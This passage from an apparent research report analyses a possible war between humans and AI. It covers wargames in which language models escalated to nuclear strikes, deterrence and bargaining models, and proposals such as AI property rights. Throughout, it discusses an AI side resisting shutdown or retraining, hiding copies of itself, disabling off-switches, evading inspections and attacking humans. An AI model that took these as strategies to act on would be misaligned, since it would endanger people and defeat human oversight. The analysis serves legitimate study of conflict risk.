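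This comparison covers only what happens after a loss, but leaders may also send drones on missions they would never give to a crew. If drones fly three times as many missions as crews would, at the same loss rate, and each loss is half as likely to lead to retaliation, retaliation becomes 1.5 times as common.

The restraint might also be one-sided in a war between humans and AI. Only humans would lose people, so the teams that lost crewed aircraft are the better guide to how humans would respond.

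In a RAND study, Wong and colleagues distinguished who makes decisions from who is at risk. People can make every decision while only drones are in danger, or a machine can make decisions that endanger a crew. They concluded that different mixes of people and machines could change how a crisis escalates. In their wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players hadn't intended. Players also signaled resolve by giving their systems more autonomy.

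A single wargame can show that unintended escalation is possible but not how common it would be. Wong and colleagues recommended running more scenarios, and suggested that researchers could learn about future accidents from cases where existing autonomous systems hit friendly forces or civilians. A war between humans and AI would also mix people and machines in an unusual way. Machines would make the decisions and take the losses on one side, while people would do much of both on the other, so the two sides might disagree about which attacks were serious.

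### Language models in command

Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each run, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

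*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly replicated the experiment, reports that the simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. Starting peace negotiations earned an escalation score of −2, and nuclear escalation earned up to 60. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions, sometimes suddenly. The experiment had no human players for comparison.

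The same year, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and compared the choices of language models with those of teams drawn from 214 national-security experts. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices. But in Payne's summary of the study (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario described the crisis, and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

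All of those models are now old. Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game in which two models repeatedly choose whether to attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a state should do in 151 imagined situations, 76 of which were crises that could escalate. None of these studies included human players.

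| Study | Models | Runs | Options | How often the models escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | Actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95% of games |
| Chupilkin | 4 | 320 games, 80 in each version | Attack or do nothing | War in 65% of games in the basic version |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | 5 in the crisis questions, from no escalation to nuclear use | Nuclear threats or use in 8% to 23% of crisis answers, depending on the model |

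Chupilkin's 65 percent is less alarming given how the instructions ranked the outcomes. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being the only victim. In a single round of this game, a player does better by attacking, whatever the opponent does. Almost all the wars in the basic version began in the first round.

When the models knew there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, as the theory of repeated games predicts. A player has no future cooperation to protect in the last round, so it should attack. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Letting the models send each other messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5 percent, although the messages weren't binding.

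Payne's 95 percent figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because it counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including threats to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

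### Why the rates differ so much

Jensen and colleagues found that each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about crises. Part of the apparent contradiction with Payne's result arises because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne asked for many in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 48 percent of games would include at least one.

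This arithmetic is a reason to worry about even matches, because if they lead to longer wars, there are more decisions that could go wrong. At the same rate, a war with ten decisions would have an 18 percent chance of a nuclear attack, and one with 80 decisions would have an 80 percent chance. Machines could also make far more decisions in a day than people do. The argument assumes that the risk per decision is the same in long and short wars, which nobody has tested.

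The rules of Payne's game explain more of the difference. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had much less effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A player could therefore gain ground by escalating and would tend to lose it by conceding. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options for giving way, though a model that gave weight to avoiding nuclear war might still have chosen one.

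After nuclear attacks and threats at this level, opponents de-escalated in only 4 of the 28 cases in which Payne could observe the next turn. Again, the rules gave them a reason to keep going. In a real war, a leader whose cities were in danger would have more to lose than points on a map.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a fixed deadline. It typically went beyond threatening to destroy cities, whereas without a deadline it typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons towards the front. It won six of its eight games against other models with a deadline and lost all four without one. Shortly before the end of a game it was losing, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

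A side that is losing power faces something like a deadline, because it will soon have no chance of winning a war, so Payne's result fits the view that rapid change is dangerous. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, some of which described the threat as existential, so the deadlines may not have caused the result. Payne also reports that models mentioned a closing window of opportunity in every game about a rising and a declining power. This is weak evidence, because Claude attributed the idea to its instructions, which it said "explicitly" stated that the opportunity might not come again.

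### Prompts and stakes

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in at least one answer and something non-nuclear in another. Such an adviser would be easy to misuse. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time, a leader who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that advice at least once.

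The models chose nuclear options more often, by up to 8.3 percentage points, when they were given sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The increase was significant for three of the eight models. The country they advised mattered more. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy. When the models advised China, a quarter of the explanations that Jensen and colleagues reviewed mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

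Even the language of a prompt can affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same crisis and changed only the prompt's language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

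In all the simulations, a model may treat a nuclear attack as a move in a game and behave differently when the weapons are real. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the related possibility that a model's answers in a test don't reflect how it would judge war elsewhere. Human wargamers don't face real danger either, but they know what fear is like. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack this restraint.

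The experiments are most relevant to wars between states that rely on AI advisers, though a real adviser would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and a person could reject its advice. The experiments are less relevant to a war between humanity and misaligned AI, because the models act as human leaders defending imaginary countries. Nobody knows whether the models would take similar risks to protect goals of their own.

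### Confidence in retaliation

A second strike is retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure they could retaliate, neither gains much by attacking first, and neither has to fear waiting. Horowitz calls a situation strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, so that any war would be deliberate.

He argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can wait for people to check a warning. One that expects to lose them in the first few minutes may automate its warning system, plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives, or authorize local commanders to launch. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system reflected this logic. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff,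 it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

AI could weaken that confidence by making it easier to find missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. To destroy an enemy's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to find them across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them all before they moved. Finding submarines is harder still, because underwater drones have limited power and can't communicate easily.

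Horowitz also notes that armed forces want systems that work and that they can control, especially when nuclear weapons are involved. Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But he expects people to be overconfident early on, when they tend to believe a new technology works better than it does. Later they may make the opposite mistake and distrust systems that have become reliable.

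Horowitz says it is too early for evidence on how AI affects nuclear stability, so his argument is a prediction. The balance of power is also not the main condition in his argument, because a small arsenal that would survive an attack can make a state feel safer than a large one that wouldn't. In an unequal conflict, though, the weaker side would usually have more reason to fear losing its forces, and so would be more tempted to automate.

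James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, is more worried about AI that advises leaders. He argues that it will be fundamentally destabilising if it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition in strategic decisions. He has also applied the stability–instability paradox to AI. The paradox is that two states that could certainly destroy each other are less likely to fight an all-out war, but may feel safer starting smaller fights because each trusts the other not to escalate. Johnson thinks this trust is misplaced, because a small fight between AI-enabled forces could escalate without either side wanting it to. He illustrates the danger with fictional scenarios, which can't show how likely it is.

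The paradox can cancel out the benefit of secure retaliation. Suppose two states have two clashes a decade, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming an all-out war, so the chance of all-out war over the decade is about 10 percent. If secure retaliation cuts the risk per clash to 1 percent but leads to ten clashes a decade, the chance is still about 10 percent. If automated decisions then raise the risk per clash to 3 percent, the chance of all-out war over the decade rises to about 26 percent.

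### Whether humans and AI could both retaliate

*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence don't apply once intelligent machines are involved. The bargaining model can still show what a second strike would have to achieve in a conflict between humans and AI. In the earlier example, two equals each win 70 percent of the time by striking first and each lose the equivalent of 10 percent of what is in dispute by fighting, so no division satisfies both.

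If each side could still retaliate after a successful surprise attack, and the attacker would lose another 10 percent as a result, striking first would be worth only 50 percent to each side. An even split would then leave neither with a reason to attack.

The same amount of retaliation would also deter unequal sides if they had the same advantage in striking first. If the AI side won 95 percent of the time when it struck first and humans won 45 percent of the time when they did, a 75–25 split in the AI side's favor would leave neither with a reason to attack. Peace in this model requires secure retaliation but not an even match. The weaker side would still get much less, and might find it harder to keep its ability to retaliate.

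Humans could threaten to destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories. The threat would survive a surprise attack only if humans could carry it out without any network the AI side might have taken over. Some existing weapons nearly meet this condition. British nuclear submarines, for example, carry handwritten letters from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Crews at data centres and power stations could also have switches that work only by hand.

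But humans depend on many of the same power stations, so the AI side might doubt that humans would carry out the threat. It might also have little to fear if it had hidden copies and its own sources of power. The threat could deter the AI side only if humans made it known, and describing the switches in enough detail to be convincing could help the AI side disable them.

An AI side could survive an attack more easily than it could retaliate. It could hide copies of itself on computers around the world, but a stored copy can't do anything until something runs it. The AI side could prepare an attack that would start automatically if it stopped responding. But this would repeat the dangers of Perimeter, because a power cut might be mistaken for the start of a war and set off the attack.

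A secure AI side would also create a problem that nuclear rivals don't have. In Saklakov's model, a system that was safe from shutdown would have less reason to revolt. But humans would then have to rely on its goals staying compatible with peace, and they wanted an off-switch because those goals might not stay that way.

### Whether any study varied the balance of power

None of these experiments changed the two sides' chances of winning while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether machines escalate more when the sides are evenly matched.

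| Study | What changed between games or questions | What it reveals about the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | Nothing about equal and unequal sides |
| Rivera and colleagues | The model and the starting situation | The countries differed in strength, but strength wasn't the variable |
| Payne | The models, the crisis and the deadline | Forces started the same in every game |
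| Chupilkin | Number of players, known end and messages | Players always faced identical incentives |
| *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | The language of the prompt | Only one side ever had nuclear weapons |

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the American think tank CSIS describes randomised crisis games it ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national-security experience, and the games varied how much they knew about a rival's use of AI. This could reveal something about uncertainty, which matters to the argument about parity, but the games didn't vary the rival's strength.

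Payne's games were probably closer to an even match than their descriptions suggest. One country had 57 percent of the nuclear power and the other had 61 percent of the conventional power. In games between different models, the country with more nuclear power won 10 of 18. With so few games, the true odds could easily have been two to one in favor of either country. The high rates of escalation therefore come from roughly even conflicts, but there were no lopsided games to compare them with, so they are not evidence that evenness caused the escalation.

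Each side's forces were also a poor predictor of who would win. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won most games with one. Its weapons were the same in both, but it was more willing to escalate under a deadline, which made it more powerful in this report's terms. An experiment on parity would therefore have to measure the odds from the results of many games instead of assuming that equal forces have equal odds.

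Jensen and colleagues come closest to varying power, because they put nine nuclear states of very different strength in the same situations. North Korea and Pakistan had the highest rates of nuclear answers and the United States had the lowest, which could mean that models associate weaker states more strongly with reliance on nuclear threats. But Israel and India also had low rates, though their arsenals are far smaller than that of the United States. The models may instead have repeated what people write about each country. When a question included an opponent, it was unnamed, so it was unclear which side was stronger.

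A better experiment would be cheap to run with language models. Researchers could keep the crisis the same and vary the forces so that one side won about 10, 50 or 90 percent of the wars. If war broke out in 60 percent of games at one balance and 75 percent at another, they would need about 150 games at each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to let players gain from a settlement, so that escalating wasn't the only way to do well.

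The experiment would be more useful if players knew the odds in half of the games and had to estimate them in the rest. If war was more common at even odds only when players had to estimate them, Blainey's explanation would look right, and better information might make parity safe. If war was also more common at even odds when players knew them, something else about an even match would have to be the cause. Human teams could play a smaller number of the same games to show whether the result was peculiar to the models.

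## Whether the two sides could limit a war or agree to end it

Once a war started, how destructive it became and how humans fared would depend partly on whether the two sides held back some of their weapons and whether they could agree to stop.

Goldstein lists several ways a war can grow. It can spread to new places, the two sides can stop sparing civilians, or they can start using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but didn't try to conquer each other's territory. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely.

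He models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which neither side knows what the other will do.

| | AI side limits its war | AI side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans limit their war** | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AI side 0.3 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | Humans 0.3, AI side 0 | 0.1 each |

Let q be the probability that the other side will hold back. Holding back is worth 0.4q, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so holding back is worth more only if q is above one half. Two sides that would both prefer a limited war may therefore fight a total one because each doubts that the other will hold back.

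These payoffs suit an even match because they are the same for both sides. Suppose instead that the AI side is strong enough to get 0.25 from a mutual total war, with its other payoffs unchanged. It should then hold back only if it thinks the probability that humans will hold back is above about 0.71. The better a side expects to do in a total war, the more assurance it needs before it will limit one, which is a point in favour of parity.

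### Limits that both sides can see

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents can settle on a limit without negotiating if it is conspicuous enough. He called such a limit a focal point. For example, if several people each have to name a positive number, and win a prize only if they all name the same one, they tend to choose 1.

Schelling's examples from war include rivers, borders, shorelines and the difference between nuclear and conventional explosives. An army that gives up the mainland but keeps an island has an obvious place to stop. A line halfway across the island would be hard to defend in negotiations, because a line a kilometre further on would look just as reasonable.

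It also matters whether each side can answer a violation in kind. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued for aiming at an enemy's armed forces rather than its civilians, because this would give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. His argument assumed that the enemy also had cities, which the United States could strike in return.

Goldstein thinks many of these limits would be missing between humans and AI. Any general-purpose AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for AIs sparing human ones. AI systems may also have no cities or farmland. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where humans couldn't bomb them without killing many people. Armies usually get weaker as they move away from home, but distance would protect neither side if both were everywhere.

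Limits on weapons might also be harder to agree on, since a ban on biological weapons would protect only humans. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may threaten AI systems no more than other weapons do. This is doubtful, because a nuclear explosion would destroy any nearby data centre.

He concludes that a war between humans and AI might inevitably become total, which is too strong. AI systems that had learned from human writing would know about borders, poison gas and the Geneva Conventions, so they would probably recognise the usual limits on war. They might lack a reason to respect those limits, but humans could supply one by offering a different kind of restraint in return. For example, humans could spare the data centres that held the AI side's backups as long as the AI side spared hospitals.

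The two sides could also avoid attacking the electricity supply, because both would need it. But cutting off the power is one of the best weapons humans would have, so they might not want to give it up.

Similarity between the two sides is not enough to keep a war limited. Britain and Germany both had cities full of civilians in the Second World War, yet each bombed the other's cities.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

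In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein propose giving both sides a reason not to attack. They note that AI systems are currently property. Owners have a reason to delete or reprogram a system whose goals overlap with theirs by only 40 percent, because one with 80 percent overlap would be worth more to them. The system has a reason to resist, and because police and governments would support the owner, it could end up fighting all of humanity.

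In their model, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack includes shutting the AI system down or retraining it.

| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI side 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI side** | Humans 0, AI side 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A side gets 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent and 3,000 from ignoring it. If the opponent attacks, the side gets 1,000 from attacking and nothing from ignoring it. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape than Goldstein's game about limited war, where a side that was sure of its opponent's restraint would hold back too.

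The difference arises because Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent has a higher payoff than peace. If the payoff for such an attack were 2,500, both sides could safely ignore each other as long as each trusted the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

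Threats of punishment don't help in this model, because an AI system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal ban on deleting AI systems might help, but only with the right payoffs. Suppose the ban still lets humans make the systems work for them, leaving a total payoff of 5,000 to divide. The AI side must get more than 1,000, or it will fight back. Humans must get more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI side alone. A division of 1,500 for the AI side and 3,500 for humans meets both conditions, but no division would if the total were 4,000 or less. Humans could also repeal the ban once it became expensive.

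A contract not to fight wouldn't be credible, because if the AI side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property. Corporations already have these rights. People could then give an AI system computing power in exchange for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal because it would be small.

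In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends trade permanently, and sides that stay at peace can keep trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that, like AIs, could copy itself and might eventually do all of the other group's work.

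### How much trade it would take

Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game like the limited war game, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 1,667 trades, peace is barely worth more than a successful attack, so a side should trade only if it is almost certain that its opponent will trade too.

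| Number of trades | Value to each side | Trade if the chance that the other side will trade is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Both sides also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

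3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Trading forever is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so even endless trade would not outweigh an attack. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year at least 80 percent as much as this year. More frequent or more valuable trades would lower that percentage. A risk that the relationship will collapse has the same effect as impatience. If that risk is 0.1 percent per trade, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each.

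A more serious problem is that the model gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, so the attacker effectively loses whatever it has already earned from trade. A real AI side could trade for years, keep the chips it had bought and then attack. To prevent this, future trade would always have to be worth more than an attack. If both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to sell after another 1,000 trades, peace would be worth 3,000 to the AI side and an attack 5,000. Humans could make the same calculation and attack first. Similarly, Chupilkin's language models went to war in every game when they knew which round would be the last.

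How long humans would have something to sell would depend partly on what the AI side was short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, using them to control repair robots leaves less computing time for finding primes. It may then gain by paying people to look after its servers, even if its robots are better at the job, because people don't need AI chips to live.

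If the system is instead short of energy, it competes with people, who need energy to survive. It would then do better to repair its own servers and seize the power supply. Even if trade continued, it might not meet Mohseni's stricter condition for humans to stay as well off as they were before AI.

Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AI systems in a wide middle range, which includes those evenly matched with humans. They exclude systems that need nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no losses, because rights would give such systems no reason for restraint. They also expect rights to make little difference to systems so weak that humans can easily control them.

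### Whether rights would only delay a war

AI systems with property could buy weapons, influence or the means to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain without rights, so granting them could at worst delay it. But if the AI side used the delay to grow stronger, humans might face a war they could no longer win.

Suppose that granting rights secures lasting peace with probability r, and otherwise leads to a later war in which humans have a 10 percent chance of winning. If the alternative is an immediate war at even odds, rights give humans a better chance of avoiding defeat when

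r + 0.1(1 − r) > 0.5

so r has to be above about 0.44. If humans would win an immediate war nine times in ten, r has to be above about 0.89. Rights are therefore a better gamble at parity than when humans are far ahead. These figures leave out the damage that a war would do even if humans won, which is a further reason to grant rights. On the other hand, the claim that war is practically certain without rights comes from the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose. If humans could remain at peace without granting rights, the case for granting them would be weaker.

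### How fighting could lead to talks

If trade failed to prevent a war, the fighting could bring the two sides closer to a settlement by revealing their strength, as Blainey argued. In the earlier example from Slantchev and Tarar's model, humans thought the AI side was equally likely to be strong or weak. They would make a low offer and risk war unless they thought the AI side had more than a two-thirds chance of being strong.

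Suppose a strong AI side wins 60 percent of battles and a weak one wins 40 percent. Once the AI side has won two more battles than it has lost, humans should put the probability that it is strong at about 69 percent. They would then make the higher offer, which a strong or a weak AI side would accept.

The two sides can best judge their relative strength from past battles if those battles are a good guide to future ones. A successful cyberattack is weak evidence of how long an AI side could keep a power station running. If the AI side is improving quickly, a battle from six months ago may also be a poor guide to its strength today.

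Two sides that agree about their strength may still keep fighting. *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007) argues that they become open to negotiation when they see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and can also see a way out. GSDRC's summary of the theory describes the stalemate as a deadlock that is painful for both sides and that neither can win by escalating. The stalemate pushes them into talks, where the prospect of a way out draws them towards a settlement.

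The United States Institute of Peace guide *Timing Mediation Initiatives* quotes the American diplomat Chester Crocker as saying that the dispute over Namibia "ripened" in the second half of 1987. But good timing doesn't guarantee that talks will succeed, according to the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000).

Critics call the theory circular, because it is hard to show that a stalemate hurt enough to bring about talks except by pointing out that talks began. In Ukraine, for example, the front had barely moved for almost four years by November 2026 and both armies had suffered heavy losses, but they were still fighting. Either the stalemate didn't hurt both governments enough or at least one still expected to do better by continuing. An outsider couldn't easily have known this in advance.

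If Zartman is right that warring sides become willing to negotiate when they are stuck in a deadlock that hurts them both, a war at parity would be easier to end in one respect, because evenly matched sides are more likely to reach a deadlock. But the deadlock might not hurt an AI side that didn't mind losing machines, and a side that expected to become much stronger wouldn't see it as a deadlock.

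Suppose the AI side has even odds of winning now and expects a 90 percent chance in a year, and humans offer it half of what is in dispute. If another year of fighting would destroy 24 percent of it, the AI side can expect about 68 percent of the current value by fighting on (0.9 × 0.76), which is more than the offer. It would accept only if the extra year would destroy more than about 44 percent, and humans might be desperate for peace well below that level.

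### Who could guarantee a settlement

The American political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiated settlements of civil wars usually fail unless an outside power guarantees them. When two states make peace, each can keep its army and go home. After a civil war, the two sides have to live in the same country, and usually at least one has to disarm and rely on its former enemy's promise not to attack.

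To end a war, humans would probably demand off-switches or control of the AI side's weapons, and the AI side might demand that humans give up the means to shut it down. Whichever side gave way first would be at the other's mercy. This problem would remain even if an AI state had fought the war, because humans and AI systems would still share power supplies and networks.

A guarantor would need to be strong enough to punish either side for breaking the agreement, which would be much easier at parity. Assume again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. If two equal sides make peace and a guarantor half as strong as one of them promises to join the victim of any attack, the attacker's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 percent. If the AI side is nine times as strong as humans, a guarantor half as strong as humans reduces the AI side's chance only from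 90 to 86 percent. To reduce it to 40 percent, the guarantor would have to be stronger than humans and the AI side put together.

It is hard to say who could guarantee a peace agreement between humans and AI. In a civil war, the guarantor can be a foreign state that has little to fear from either side. A state that had stayed out of a war with AI would still have a human population, which the AI side could threaten. Its government would also have to promise to fight other humans if they broke the agreement, and the AI side might not believe that promise.

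AI systems that had stayed neutral could act as guarantors of an agreement. But humans would need to know that these systems weren't secretly on the AI side, and the AI side would worry that humans could retrain them.

Without a guarantor, each side would need a continuing reason to keep the settlement, such as the other's ability to hurt it. Salib and Goldstein note that even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make it risky for the AI side to attack. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing that production might hurt the AI side much more than humans, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The AI side would want similar security, but humans would find it hard to let an opponent they had just fought keep the means to hurt them.

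### Whether a truce would favour the AI side

A truce would help whichever side could gain strength faster while it lasted. If the AI side's strength relative to humans doubled every year, a one-year truce would turn even odds into two to one in its favour. If it doubled every four months, the odds would become eight to one.

The earlier condition for preventive war implies that humans at even odds would accept a one-year truce only if they expected their chance of winning to stay above about 0.42. This would require the AI side's relative strength to take more than about two years to double.

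A truce could favor either side. If the war had destroyed the AI side's chip factories, humans might rebuild faster, especially if they used the truce to build power stations and communications that the AI side couldn't reach. If the AI side expected to fall behind, it would be the one with a reason to resume fighting. The effect would also depend on the truce's terms. Reopening trade could give the AI side the chips and repairs it lacked, while keeping chip production shut down could hold the balance steady.

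### Proposed remedies

Goldstein suggests creating a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. Its border would be a focal point, and fighting over the border would be less dangerous than fighting everywhere. If the AI side moved its data centres there, humans could attack them without bombing their own cities. The AI side would also have something valuable to lose.

A separate territory for the AI side would help limit a war only if most of that side's computing power moved there. If it kept hidden copies elsewhere, the border would do little to limit the war. A territory could also bring an even match closer by giving scattered AI systems a place to gather strength. Goldstein separately proposes making it harder for AI systems to act together by building them in very different ways and encouraging each to identify with an existing country. An AI state would tend to make it easier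 for them to act together.

He also revives an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. Humans could publish a "price list" stating how they would retaliate for each kind of attack. For example, the list could match each city to a cluster of computers, which humans would destroy if the AI side destroyed the city. This would create a limit where no natural one existed, and it could prevent escalation because each side would know in advance where the retaliation was supposed to stop.

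It would be hard to decide how much retaliation to threaten for each attack. If the AI side ran on 100 similar clusters and had good backups, losing one would reduce its computing power by about 1 percent, and it could later replace the loss. Humans could threaten to destroy 30 clusters for each city they lost, but they would have to know where the clusters were and be able to reach them. If the clusters were in other cities, retaliation would kill the people humans were trying to protect. A set schedule of retaliation would therefore work better if the AI side already had a separate territory.

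Limits on AI capabilities would address the problem of an AI side growing stronger during a truce. They could also keep it from becoming so capable that it no longer has reason to trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities secret. They suggest requiring AI systems to keep records of how they use their computing power and to share copies of their models with regulators.

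Property rights would make such rules easier to enforce, because a system that owned something could pay a fine. But a system can't pay more than it owns, and no fine would deter an upgrade that let it take over the courts. Suppose a secret upgrade is worth 100 to an AI system and regulators have a 20 percent chance of detecting it. The fine has to be more than 500 to deter the system. If the system owns only 300, regulators would have to raise their chance of detection to more than one in three or threaten something other than a fine.

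Inspections are also risky for the side that allows them. Regulators who examined a copy of a model could learn how to disable it, so an evenly matched AI side might refuse inspections for the same reason it would refuse an off-switch. Inspections would be much easier to establish while humans could still insist on them.

Mohseni's argument for making commitments before humans lose their leverage applies to all these remedies. Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument for granting AI systems rights before they become dangerous. Granting rights early would be more convincing than a promise, because humans would be sharing gains from systems they could still exploit. It would also show the AI side that humans intended to trade, before that side had to decide whether to attack.

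Giving AI systems rights early would bind only humans, because today's systems can't make promises on behalf of more powerful systems that don't exist yet. Humans would therefore need something more durable than a promise in return, such as reliable inspections or control over the supply of chips.

AI systems might doubt that even humans would keep their side of the bargain. One objection to granting rights early is that humans might be unable to take them back. Salib and Goldstein answer that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against sharing the world with them, and the rights would not prevent people from acting. This makes rights less dangerous to grant, but it also makes them less valuable to an AI system, which could keep every agreement and still lose its rights because of what other systems had done. A system that expected others to revolt might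 decide that joining them was safer than staying loyal. A law that allowed punishment only of the systems responsible would give it more reason to stay out, if it believed humans would follow the law after an attack.
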